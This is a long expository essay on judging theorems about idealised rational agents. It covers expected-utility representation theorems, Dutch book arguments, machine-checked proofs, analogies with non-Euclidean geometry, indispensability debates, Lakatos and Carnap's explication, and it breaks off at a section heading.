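# How to Judge Theorems about Ideal Rational Agents: Proof, Considered Judgement and Empirical Test

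## What do these theorems say, and what claims are made with them?

Decision theory is the study of choice, especially when the chooser is uncertain of the outcome. Economists, statisticians and philosophers all work on it, and much of what they share consists of theorems about idealised agents. An idealised agent is a mathematically defined chooser or believer with properties no real agent has. For instance, it may be able to compare any two options, or it may already know everything that follows from its beliefs. The best-known of these theorems comes from a 1944 book on games by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

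They were answering a doubt from early in the twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto and other economists argued that people's choices reveal only an order of preference. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can number the drinks 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 2 and 1 would record the same order. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened the practice of judging risky options by their average value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of two items numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of two items numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, the top item could be numbered 10 instead of 5, and the second gamble would then average 5 and look better.

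### Utilities from preferences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that the way out was to ask the agent about gambles as well as sure things, and von Neumann later rediscovered this. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. The prize of a lottery may itself be a lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent with preferences over all the lotteries on some finite set of outcomes, and its usual modern form has four axioms.

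- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries A and B, the agent holds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both, in which case it is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
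- *Independence.* Take any third lottery C and any probability p above zero. The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, where a is positive. A further assumption, usually left implicit, is that the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the outcomes, not about how many stages a lottery takes to reach them.

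The Encyclopedia's holiday example shows where the numbers come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for sure. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's value is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, its value is 4, which is the same fact in other units.

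So far we have only measured her preferences, but the axioms start to constrain her when she faces a new choice. Suppose ticket X gives a 40% chance of Bangkok and otherwise Amsterdam, while ticket Y gives a 35% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok in X with the lottery she considers equally good, a 75% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. X then amounts to a 30% chance of Cardiff (0.4 × 0.75), against 35% for Y, so Y is better. The expected utilities, 0.30 for X and 0.35 for Y, give the same ranking. If she still prefers X, she has violated one of the axioms, and no assignment of utilities will fit all her preferences.

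Decision theorists call a result of this form a representation theorem: a proof that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. This does not imply that the agent calculates anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries with given probabilities, such as bets at roulette, but most choices in life do not come with probabilities. Leonard Savage therefore replaced lotteries with acts, whose outcomes depend on how the world is, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). Suppose a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The act of breaking the sixth egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if that egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. If an agent's preferences over all such acts obey Savage's own axioms, one can recover the agent's utilities and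 a unique set of probabilities from those preferences.

### Credences and the Dutch book

Those probabilities stand for credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers from 0 to 1. One common way to specify a credence is by the price someone puts on a bet. The philosopher Hajek gives the simplest case, in which a credence of one half in heads corresponds to valuing a bet at 50 cents if it pays a dollar on heads.

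Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. She will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1.00 if it rains and another 0.60 for a bet that returns 1.00 if it stays dry, for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of the bets will win, so she gets back 1.00 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, a bookmaker would buy the two bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

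The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that if a set of betting prices breaks any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The axioms rule out prices below zero, fix the price of a tautology at 1, and make the price of "A or B" the sum of the separate prices when A and B cannot both be true. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses for certain.

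The axiom about tautologies is more demanding than it looks. For "it will rain or it will not", a credence of 1 costs nobody any effort. But theorists often extend the axiom to all logical truths, some of which take pages to prove, and no mechanical procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is one. An agent that satisfied the extended axiom would need *logical omniscience*, the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Savage saw how much this asks. Anyone who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand, and would have no reason to study the subject. Dutch books make no allowance for the rest of us. A student with credence 0.5 in a formula that is in fact a logical truth will sell for 0.50 a bet that is bound to pay 1.00, although 0.5 may be the sensible credence for someone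 without a proof. (Logical induction, a theory from 2016, starts from reasoners who have only limited time to compute.)

### Four claims made with one theorem

None of the theorems so far contains the word "ought". The Encyclopedia's entry therefore distinguishes the Dutch book theorem, which is about bets, from the Dutch book argument, which concludes that people ought to obey the probability axioms. The argument needs further premises about what credences are and why a possible loss matters. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a similar distinction, though here it helps to separate four things rather than two.

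- The proof claim: preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation.
- The adequacy claim: "preference", "option" and "utility", as the theorem defines them, capture the informal notions that go by those names.
- The normative claim: agents ought to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.
- The descriptive claim: real agents do have such preferences, or will come to have them.

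Only an invalid step in the reasoning, or a set of preferences that obeys the axioms but has no utility function, can count against the proof claim. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, gave a machine-checked proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gave another in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

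Li's version shows that even a perfect proof check can miss a flaw in the axioms. As Li prints them, continuity applies to any three lotteries ranked best, middle and worst, even when the middle one is exactly as good as the best. It requires the agent to strictly prefer some mixture of the best and worst to the middle one. If the middle lottery is the best lottery itself, the agent must prefer some mixture of the best and something worse to the best, but independence makes every such mixture worse than the best. Only an agent indifferent among all lotteries can satisfy both axioms, so the theorem in that form, though validly derived, does not apply to any agent who prefers one lottery to another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* avoids the problem with a small change, applying continuity only where the middle lottery lies strictly between the other two. A proof checker would not detect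 the need for this change, because the mismatch is between the formal axioms and the ones the author meant.

That is a slip and is easy to fix. Harder questions about adequacy arise when the formal definition is exactly the one its author wanted. A case where the defined term applies and the ordinary notion doesn't, or the reverse, counts against the adequacy claim. For example, if "preference" means a disposition to choose, as one school of economists defines it, then completeness holds almost automatically, because a person made to choose will pick something. If it means a judgement that one thing is better, completeness is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone need be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. "Utility" has a similar problem. Two travellers may both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from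 Amsterdam up to Cardiff on a utility scale, though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad of the three. Nothing in the theorem justifies reading utility as an amount of satisfaction that can be compared between people.

The normative claim is judged by considered judgement, meaning verdicts that survive reflection, and by arguments built on those verdicts. It is weakened when someone breaks an axiom and, on reflection, still seems reasonable. Jacob Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, treated the question as one of logic. On this view, "should" means what it means when we say that people should calculate a room's floor area by multiplying its length and width, not adding them. People who do otherwise are not acting reasonably, and psychological findings are irrelevant. The comparison works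 for whatever follows from the axioms but is weaker for the axioms themselves, since independence is not a truth of arithmetic and needs an argument.

Some of the axioms have better arguments behind them than others. One argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a woman finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A, which leaves her where she began but a dollar poorer. Savage appealed to introspection instead. When he noticed such a circle in his own preferences, he felt the discomfort of a contradiction and found one of the three preferences easy to reverse. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, think transitivity is the only one of the four axioms that can confidently be called a requirement of reason, and they regard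 continuity as a mathematical convenience. Many people would deny that any chance of winning $10 could compensate for a risk of death, which seems to violate continuity. The standard reply is that the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Savage was tempted to drop completeness, the requirement that every pair of acts be ranked. He guessed that doing so would prove unfruitful, but added that only enthusiastic exploration could tell. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness. A critic can therefore reject completeness as a norm and still keep much of the mathematics.

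Whether the descriptive claim is true depends on how people actually choose. If people reliably choose X over Y in cases like the traveller's, the claim is false of those people. Savage expected such failures and called the postulates, taken as psychology, a "crude and shallow empirical theory", useful within limited domains. The most famous contrary evidence comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, in which many people violate independence.

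### How one formula comes to serve two claims

The central claim of expected utility theory is that A is at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B). This formula doesn't specify whose ranking it describes. It is a hypothesis that a survey could refute if the ranking is that of shoppers in a particular town, but a standard for criticising those shoppers if the ranking is the one a reasonable person would have. Savage presented both interpretations of his first postulate and chose the normative one as what mattered for his book.

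Others use both at once. Beck and Jahn describe a method from health economics in which researchers ask people to rank medical treatments, some safe and some risky, and fit a psychologically realistic model to the answers. From that model they derive an expected-utility model of each person, which they use to tell the same people how they should have ranked the treatments. This is fine as long as someone gives a reason for the "should", but Beck and Jahn complain that the researchers offer little insight into what makes the model a good guide.

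Writers often give no reason for moving from the adequacy claim to the normative claim, because the word "rational" seems to supply one. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, quotes a well-known book by the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, for whom defining rational preference is "ipso facto to say how one ought rationally to prefer and choose". The quoted sentence makes the move without an argument. Małecka objects that a definition of rationality only fixes what it is to be rational, just as a definition of altruism does not oblige anyone to be altruistic. A defender could reply that "rational" is already a term of approval, so no further argument is needed. But the dispute would then be over whether the axioms deserve that term.

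People can slide from the descriptive claim to the normative one, or the other way. When experiments began to go against expected utility theory, economists could stop presenting it as a description and keep it as a standard. Some historians suspect that this was a defensive move, but that doesn't fit Paul Samuelson. Małecka reports that he attacked the theory as a description and was defending it as a norm before Allais presented his choices in Paris in 1952. Evidence can still count against the theory when it is treated as a norm. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that Savage's normative case itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

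The opposite mistake is to infer norms from behaviour. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2012) warns against assuming that people are rational and drawing norms from what they do. Anyone who does this will probably conclude that people are rational and that nobody needs help in choosing. Baron thinks economics long made roughly this mistake.

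Money pumps and Dutch books are coherence arguments. They start from the fact that someone could exploit an agent that violates certain axioms, and conclude that agents should obey the axioms, or that they will. Even the claim that agents should obey them is disputable. The agent can decline to bet, and if a bookmaker took the other side of every bet in a Dutch book, the agent would be certain to gain. Hajek used this possibility to build a mirror-image "Czech book" argument for violating the axioms. (He blocks the mirror image by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.) The claim that agents will obey the axioms depends on different facts. Someone must actually exploit the agent, the losses must be large enough to matter, and the agent must respond by changing its preferences rather than, say, avoiding bookmakers.

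## What does a proof settle, and can experience overturn it?

For about two thousand years Euclid's geometry was the standard example of certain knowledge, and philosophers still use it to work out what a proof establishes. In *Non-Euclidean Geometry and Physics*, Einstein (1925) called the earliest geometry a primitive kind of physics, in which a line was straight if its points lined up along one's gaze or followed a taut thread. Euclid turned this into a deductive system, stating a few postulates and aiming to derive everything else from them.

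Euclid's derivations had gaps. A median of a triangle is a line from one corner to the middle of the opposite side, and all three medians meet at a single point. Hempel (1945), in *Geometry and Empirical Science*, points out that the usual proof draws two medians and assumes that they cross inside the triangle. This doesn't follow from Euclid's postulates, although anyone can see it in the figure. To prove that two triangles match if they agree in two sides and the angle between them, Euclid imagined moving one triangle on top of the other, which relies on our experience of rigid bodies. The mathematician David Hilbert closed such gaps in 1899 by adding postulates, including several about the order of points on a line.

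Once every assumption is stated, any theorem T has the form "if P1 and P2 and ... and Pn, then T", where each P is a postulate. Hempel thought this explained why mathematics is certain. A proof brings out something the postulates already contain, even if nobody had noticed it, and adds no claim about the world that an observation might contradict. But this certainty covers only the whole "if ... then" statement, not the postulates themselves. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found that they could do without one of Euclid's postulates.

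### Rival geometries

Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the claim that through any point not on a given line, there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. It seemed less obvious than his other postulates, and many people tried to derive it from them. In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently assumed instead that there are at least two such lines, and obtained a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Bernhard Riemann later assumed that there are none. With changes to some other postulates, this gives a geometry in which the angles add up to more than 180 degrees.

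The surface of a globe shows how this is possible, if "straight line" means a great circle such as the equator. A path from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back up to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

Mathematicians judged the new geometries by whether they were consistent. They built models of these geometries inside Euclid's, so that any contradiction in a new geometry would produce one in Euclid's. Therefore, if Euclid's geometry is consistent, nobody can derive the parallel postulate from his other postulates. Hempel further concluded that the postulates of any of these geometries, Euclid's included, cannot be assertions of pure mathematics, because pure mathematics includes all the geometries and they contradict one another.

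Hilbert's plane geometry leaves six terms undefined, among them "point", "straight line" and "between". If we replace these with "object of kind 1", "object of kind 2", "relation No. 1" and so on, every proof still works, and a logician who had never heard of geometry could check it. Einstein (1921), in *Geometry and Experience*, described the words of such a system as empty schemata that get whatever meaning they have from the axioms. This is why he said that the propositions of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality, and do not refer to reality as far as they are certain.

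### How to test a geometry

To get a claim about the world, someone has to attach the terms to things. Einstein did this with one added sentence, that solid bodies can be arranged relative to each other in the ways that Euclid's geometry allows for its figures. He called the combination "practical geometry" and counted it as a branch of physics. Another option is to let "straight line" mean the path of a light ray, so that the theorem about triangles predicts the result of a measurement. Hempel recounts that Carl Friedrich Gauss sighted between three mountain tops and found that the angles added up to 180 degrees, within the limits of error. (Historians have since questioned whether Gauss meant this as a test of Euclid.)

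Suppose Gauss had found that the angles of a triangle added up to 181 degrees. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that we could keep Euclid's geometry by supposing that some force had bent the light. We always test a geometry together with a body of physics, including the theory of the instruments, and we can't tell from a failed prediction alone which of the two to change.

Reichenbach (1958), in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, illustrated the difficulty with two imaginary populations. One lives on a huge sheet of glass that is flat except for a hemispherical hump, which they discover by measuring distances. The other lives on a flat plane below, where light from above casts the shadow of everything on the glass. A force on the plane changes the length of every object there, so that a measuring rod is always as long as the shadow of a rod above it. The people below therefore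 get the same measurements and also conclude that their surface has a hump.

If the force were heat, they could detect it, because copper and wooden rods expand by different amounts and would give different geometries. But they could never detect a force that affects all materials alike and that no wall blocks. Reichenbach called this a universal force. He concluded that nobody can say whether the lower surface is really flat until someone defines what it means for two lengths in different places to be equal. He called this a *coordinative definition*, since it ties a concept to a real object, such as a particular kind of rod. The choice of definition is arbitrary, but once someone has made it, measurement can determine the shape of the surface.

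Poincaré expected physicists to keep Euclid's geometry for good because it is the simplest. Einstein agreed with him in principle, because no real rod is perfectly rigid and a finished physics would explain rods rather than start from them. But physics was far from finished, and Einstein thought that rods and clocks had to serve in the meantime as the link between geometry and experience. He also thought there was evidence that they were suitable. Atoms of one element all emit light at the same sharp frequencies, which they would not do if two clocks that once ran at the same rate could later differ because of where they had been.

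Hempel replied to Poincaré that we should seek simplicity in geometry and physics together. General relativity uses a more complicated geometry than Euclid's, but its geometry and physics together fit the astronomical evidence better than Euclid's geometry with extra forces added. Physicists therefore gave up the claim that rods and light rays obey Euclid's postulates. They had no reason to reject any of his theorems, and mathematicians still prove new theorems in Euclidean geometry. Physicists replaced Euclid's geometry with Riemann's, which he had worked out some sixty years earlier with no application in view.

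### A theorem about preferences, or liquids

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can lose its usual meaning in the same way. Suppose "lottery" means a blend of liquids that neither shrink nor swell when mixed, "probability" means "share of the volume", and "at least as good as" means "at least as dense as". All four axioms still hold. Any two blends are comparable in density, and the comparisons are transitive. If one liquid is denser than a second and the second is denser than a third, some blend of the first and third has exactly the density of the second. Mixing each of two blends with the same share of a third leaves the denser one denser. The theorem therefore gives a function u on the pure liquids whose average ranks all the blends correctly, and u is density, up to the choice of zero and unit.

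Nobody would infer that liquids are rational, or that they ought to be. Water and alcohol take up less room mixed than apart. Because of effects like this, two liquids of equal density may give blends of different density when mixed with the same third liquid, which violates the independence axiom. A chemist would conclude that these liquids don't satisfy the axioms and wouldn't doubt the theorem.

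Computer-checked proofs show how little the meaning of the words matters to a proof. The version by Parsert and Kaliszyk uses Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof. Its main theorem is about any finite, non-empty set of outcomes and any relation between lotteries on that set. If the relation were renamed "denser than" throughout, the program would still accept the proof.

The program guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms as typed. This is useful because people skip steps. Independence, for example, concerns what happens when we replace the first part of a mixture, so Parsert and Kaliszyk had to prove separately that, for two equally good lotteries, it makes no difference whether they come first or second. They remark that the literature never mentions this lemma, although it is less trivial than it looks. Hempel's complaint about the crossing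 medians also concerned a skipped step, and the program would have rejected Euclid's argument there because it cannot rely on the figure.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the choice of definitions, which can contain assumptions about agents. The Isabelle proof defines a lottery as a list of final probabilities, which builds in the assumption that agents don't care about stages. The formal system therefore cannot describe someone who dislikes two-stage lotteries, and it has no axiom that such a person would violate. Li, whose proof treats mixtures in the same way, credits formal verification with eliminating implicit assumptions. It does eliminate them from the reasoning, but the program does not flag those contained in definitions.

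A reader also has to check which statements the proof connects. Parsert and Kaliszyk separately define a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function in their files, but note that they have not yet proved any relation between it and the system in which they prove the theorem. None of this is a reason to distrust machine checking, which is spreading to other parts of the subject. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers a representation theorem by Peter Wakker in which overall utility is a sum of separate utilities, and reports that searches of the main proof libraries found no earlier version. Such a check makes the proof claim about as secure as any claim can be, but leaves the support for the adequacy, normative and descriptive claims unchanged.

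### Tying "preference" to choices, and to reasons

Suppose we stipulate that a woman prefers A to B if she takes A when offered both. This is a coordinative definition in which a choice replaces the measuring rod, and it makes independence a prediction about what she will choose. If her earlier choices placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale, and she then takes ticket X over ticket Y, something in the theory is wrong.

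As in geometry, it isn't obvious what to revise when the theory conflicts with what we observe. An economist can give up independence, or she can say that the traveller misread the ticket, changed her mind between the two choices, or cares about something that the description of the outcomes left out. The last reply can work like a universal force. Suppose someone trades A for B, B for C, and C for A again. If "A after giving up C" is a different outcome from "A at the start", her trades don't show that her preferences are circular. If a theorist can always redescribe the outcomes this way, no pattern of choices will count as a violation of transitivity, but her theory will no longer predict anything. To keep it testable, she has to state beforehand which differences between outcomes count.

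With that rule in place, the descriptive claim is in much the same position as practical geometry, and observation can go for or against it. The normative claim is harder to fit into this scheme. Read "A is at least as good as B" as "it is reasonable to choose A over B". The axioms then make a claim that people can accept or reject, but it is unclear what anyone should measure. Defining reasonable preferences as those that obey the axioms would not help, for the reason Małecka gave: a definition obliges nobody to comply. (Replacing an informal notion with an exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, has standards of its own.)

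A more promising idea is to define a reasonable preference as one that people still hold after careful reflection. Considered judgements resemble measuring rods in one respect, since we can detect distortions in both and try to correct for them. If someone's verdict changes when the same question is phrased in terms of losses instead of gains, something is distorting her judgement, just as a disagreement between copper and wooden rods reveals the effect of heat.

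Suppose everyone rejected the independence axiom after reflecting as fully as they could. Could they all be mistaken? Reichenbach would say that a distortion shared by every possible measuring rod makes no factual difference and that we are free to define it away, but far fewer people would say this of a shared mistake about what is reasonable. Some philosophers do hold that being reasonable is nothing more than surviving reflection, and for them a survey of reflective people could test the normative claim directly. Everyone else needs an argument for the axioms. Observation may support some of its premises, for instance that people who violate transitivity lose money, but it will not supply the premise that links the loss to what they ought to prefer.

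### Does mathematics itself depend on experience?

The philosopher W. V. Quine denied the clean line drawn so far between mathematics, which is judged by proof, and sciences that are judged by observation. When a prediction fails, logic doesn't determine which of the assumptions behind it to give up, and in most sciences some of those assumptions are mathematical. By the same reasoning, a successful prediction supports all of them together. This view, which philosophers call confirmational holism, extends Poincaré's point about geometry and physics to everything.

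Holism helps support a famous argument that numbers and sets exist, which philosophers attribute to Quine and Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives this version.

- *First premise.* We ought to believe in all the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories, and in no others.
- *Second premise.* Mathematical entities are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
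- *Conclusion.* We ought to believe in mathematical entities.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first has two parts with different sources. "No others" comes from naturalism, the view that science, with philosophy as a part of it, is our only guide to what exists. "All" comes from holism: if evidence confirms a theory as a whole, it confirms the numbers in the theory along with the electrons. (The argument has outgrown the men it is named after. Putnam rejected key elements of this version in 2012, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* record.)

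As for the second premise, an entity is dispensable if we can remove it from a theory and still have an attractive theory. Hartry Field tried to show that numbers are dispensable by restating a large part of Newton's theory of gravity without them. On his view, adding mathematics to a theory stated without numbers shortens derivations but yields no new conclusions about the physical world, so mathematics can be useful without being true. Representation theorems suggest a similar attitude to utilities, which need not stand for anything beyond the agent's comparisons between lotteries. But this alone would not remove mathematics from decision theory, since the lotteries themselves contain probabilities.

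The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses real numbers and finite sums, which physics needs whatever economists discover. If expected utility theory fails as an account of how shoppers behave, a holist such as Quine will therefore revise the psychology long before the arithmetic. In principle, Quine thought, experience could lead us to revise even the laws of logic. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which states that every proposition is either true or not. Someone who abandoned a rule used in the proof would lose her reason for relying on it, but she would still have to admit that the proof follows the old rules correctly.

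### Maddy's objections

Penelope Maddy, a philosopher of mathematics, accepts naturalism and thinks it counts against holism. Naturalists should respect the way scientists work, and scientists don't believe every part of a successful theory. Their attitudes range from belief through tolerance to rejection. They often assume that water is infinitely deep when they analyse waves, and that matter is continuous when they do fluid dynamics, though they know both assumptions are false. So their use of a piece of mathematics is poor evidence that they take it to be true.

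Her other main objection is that if holism were right, set theorists ought to be watching the latest developments in physics, and they don't. The standard axioms of set theory leave some questions open, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. To settle these questions, set theorists look for new axioms and argue for the candidates on mathematical grounds. The philosophers Newstead and Franklin credit Maddy with the reminder that pure mathematics has its own norms, under which people accept a statement almost solely because someone has proved it from accepted axioms. Quine was less respectful of mathematics with no physical application, and he called the higher parts of set theory "mathematical recreation".

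Elliott Sober argues that an observation supports a hypothesis by favouring it over a competitor. Competing scientific theories all use the same core of mathematics, so he concludes that no experiment favours that core over an alternative.

Anderson (2001), in *Indispensability and Naturalism*, reports Mark Colyvan's reply that Maddy relies on an unsatisfactory conception of naturalism. Quine holds that philosophy is continuous with science, so a naturalist may criticise what scientists do and need not simply record it. This helps with the set theorists, because a Quinean can tell them to take more interest in applications. It helps less with the infinitely deep ocean, which nobody should believe in on any conception of naturalism. A defender of the indispensability argument does better to say that infinite depth is dispensable. Physicists have equations for waves in water of any depth, and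 the simpler equations for infinite depth give nearly the same answers once the water is deeper than about half a wavelength. The assumption that matter is continuous may be harder to remove.

The dispute matters for ideal agents because a holist seems committed to treating them as she treats numbers. Imagine that a model in which every consumer has complete preferences predicted prices very well. If evidence confirms whole theories, this success would confirm that consumers can rank any two options, which nobody believes. On Maddy's view, economists can assume completeness as physicists assume that water is infinitely deep, and the model's success would not be evidence that the assumption is true. A holist could reply that completeness is dispensable, and Aumann's theory without it gives that reply some support. The two sides disagree about what to believe about consumers, and neither has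 to question any step of the proof.

Maddy's and Sober's objections have shifted attention to a version of the argument based on the role of mathematics in explanation. The stock example is a group of North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. A predator with a four-year cycle would meet a 12-year cicada every time the cicada emerged, but a 13-year one only every 52 years. Some biologists think that natural selection favoured prime cycles for this reason, and the philosopher Alan Baker argues that the explanation depends essentially on number theory. The Dutch book theorem might play a similar role in explaining why a bookmaker's prices on all the horses in a race rarely add up to less than the winning payout. If they did, customers would buy the whole set and profit for certain. If some bookmaker did offer such prices year after year, the mistake would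 be in the assumption that customers notice.

### Lakatos and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos also thought that mathematics resembles science, but he was interested in how counterexamples work, not in testing mathematics in laboratories. His *Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom about Euler's formula, according to which the number of corners of any polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents Cauchy's proof, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest out flat.

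A student then produces a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the count for the inner and outer surfaces together as 4 (16 corners minus 24 edges plus 12 faces). Another student demands that the teacher scrap the conjecture. He refuses, because the counterexample also shows where the proof went wrong. Removing one face is not enough to flatten the hollow cube, since the inner surface remains closed. The theorem could be restricted to solids for which this step works, or "polyhedron" could be defined so that the hollow cube counts as two. Lakatos thinks mathematics normally develops this way, with proofs and concepts improving together and the watertight deduction from exact definitions coming late.

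In a later paper he extended the idea to axioms by contrasting two kinds of deductive system, as Shi (2022) explains in *The Quasi-Empirical Epistemology of Mathematics*. In a "Euclidean" theory we are sure of the axioms, and proofs pass the axioms' truth down to the theorems. In a "quasi-empirical" theory we are surer of some consequences than of the axioms. A false consequence shows that at least one axiom is false, though a true one doesn't prove the axioms. Bertrand Russell had noticed that mathematics often works in the second way. If someone's logical principles contradicted simple arithmetic, we would change the principles.

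Lakatos thought that an axiom could be discredited by leading to a contradiction or by clashing with the informal theory that the axioms were meant to capture. Russell found a contradiction in an early axiom of set theory, which stated that every property determines a set. He applied it to the property of not being a member of itself. The resulting set is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so most mathematicians dropped the axiom. Neither kind of failure is found by observing the outside world, which is why Lakatos wrote "quasi-empirical" and not "empirical".

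Shi rejects the view on both counts. Some mathematicians keep the old axiom and tolerate the contradiction by working in a logic where a contradiction does not imply everything. Mathematicians also often give up their informal ideas instead. In the nineteenth century, they were shocked to find that their definition of the real numbers allowed a continuous curve with no slope at any point, but they kept the definition and got used to the curve. Shi also denies that experience can overturn an axiom, since general relativity left Euclidean geometry a legitimate part of mathematics.

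These objections count against the claim that a bad consequence always refutes. They count less against the weaker claim that it gives a reason to reconsider, and Shi notes that Lakatos himself wrote that a clash with informal ideas only "suggests a falsification". The weaker claim fits decision theory well. Savage's remark about the digits of π and the case against Li's continuity axiom both give a reason to reconsider axioms by deriving an absurd consequence from them. That consequence counts against the axioms only if the derivation is valid.

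Shi concludes that mathematicians accept a system for practical reasons and can work with several incompatible ones side by side. Euclid's geometry coexists with Riemann's, and a theory of choice without independence can likewise coexist, as mathematics, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But someone offered tickets X and Y can take only one. If one theory requires her to take Y and the other allows either, knowing that both are consistent doesn't help her decide which theory to follow.

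## How can one tell whether a definition captures rational belief or choice?

Two consistent theories of choice can disagree about tickets X and Y because they apply the word "rational" to different preferences. Choosing between the theories therefore partly means choosing a definition, and Carnap worked out how to judge definitions in the 1940s. For him, *explication* meant replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose.

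*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) illustrates Carnap's four criteria with one of his own examples, in which temperature replaces "warmer" as we feel it.

- *Similarity.* The new concept can do the old one's work in most cases. What feels warmer usually has the higher temperature.
- *Exactness.* Explicit rules govern its use. For temperature, the rules refer to thermometers.
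- *Fruitfulness.* It helps people to formulate general laws or theorems. Temperature appears in the law relating the pressure and volume of a gas.
- *Simplicity.* The concept, and the laws it appears in, are as simple as the other criteria permit.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a definition can sacrifice some similarity to do better on the others. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but zoologists stopped counting them as fish because the narrower concept was more useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, explication in Carnap's sense has no single correct result, and several replacements for one concept can coexist. Carnap offered two for "the evidence confirms the hypothesis": that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable, or only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Using both meanings at once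 leads to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that giving an exact scientific concept to someone puzzled by an ordinary one changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who cuts specimens with a microtome is not evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife, because the work requires a finer tool.

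Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, points out that Strawson's inquirer has a question about an ordinary concept, whereas the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives. Maher argues that explication can help to answer the inquirer's question indirectly. Trying to state the question exactly often reveals that it was incomplete. If the new concept has matched the old one in other cases, it will probably match in the disputed case too. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces us. Pinder thinks that Strawson asked for more, because a puzzled person also needs to know why the wrong answer seemed right.

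Whether it is unreasonable to prefer ticket X is a different question from whether a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. But the proof that her preferences do not satisfy all four can be put in plain words. It shows that she accepted a swap on its own and then objected to the same swap inside a ticket. She can consider whether that objection is reasonable without having heard of the independence axiom.

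### A definition that succeeded

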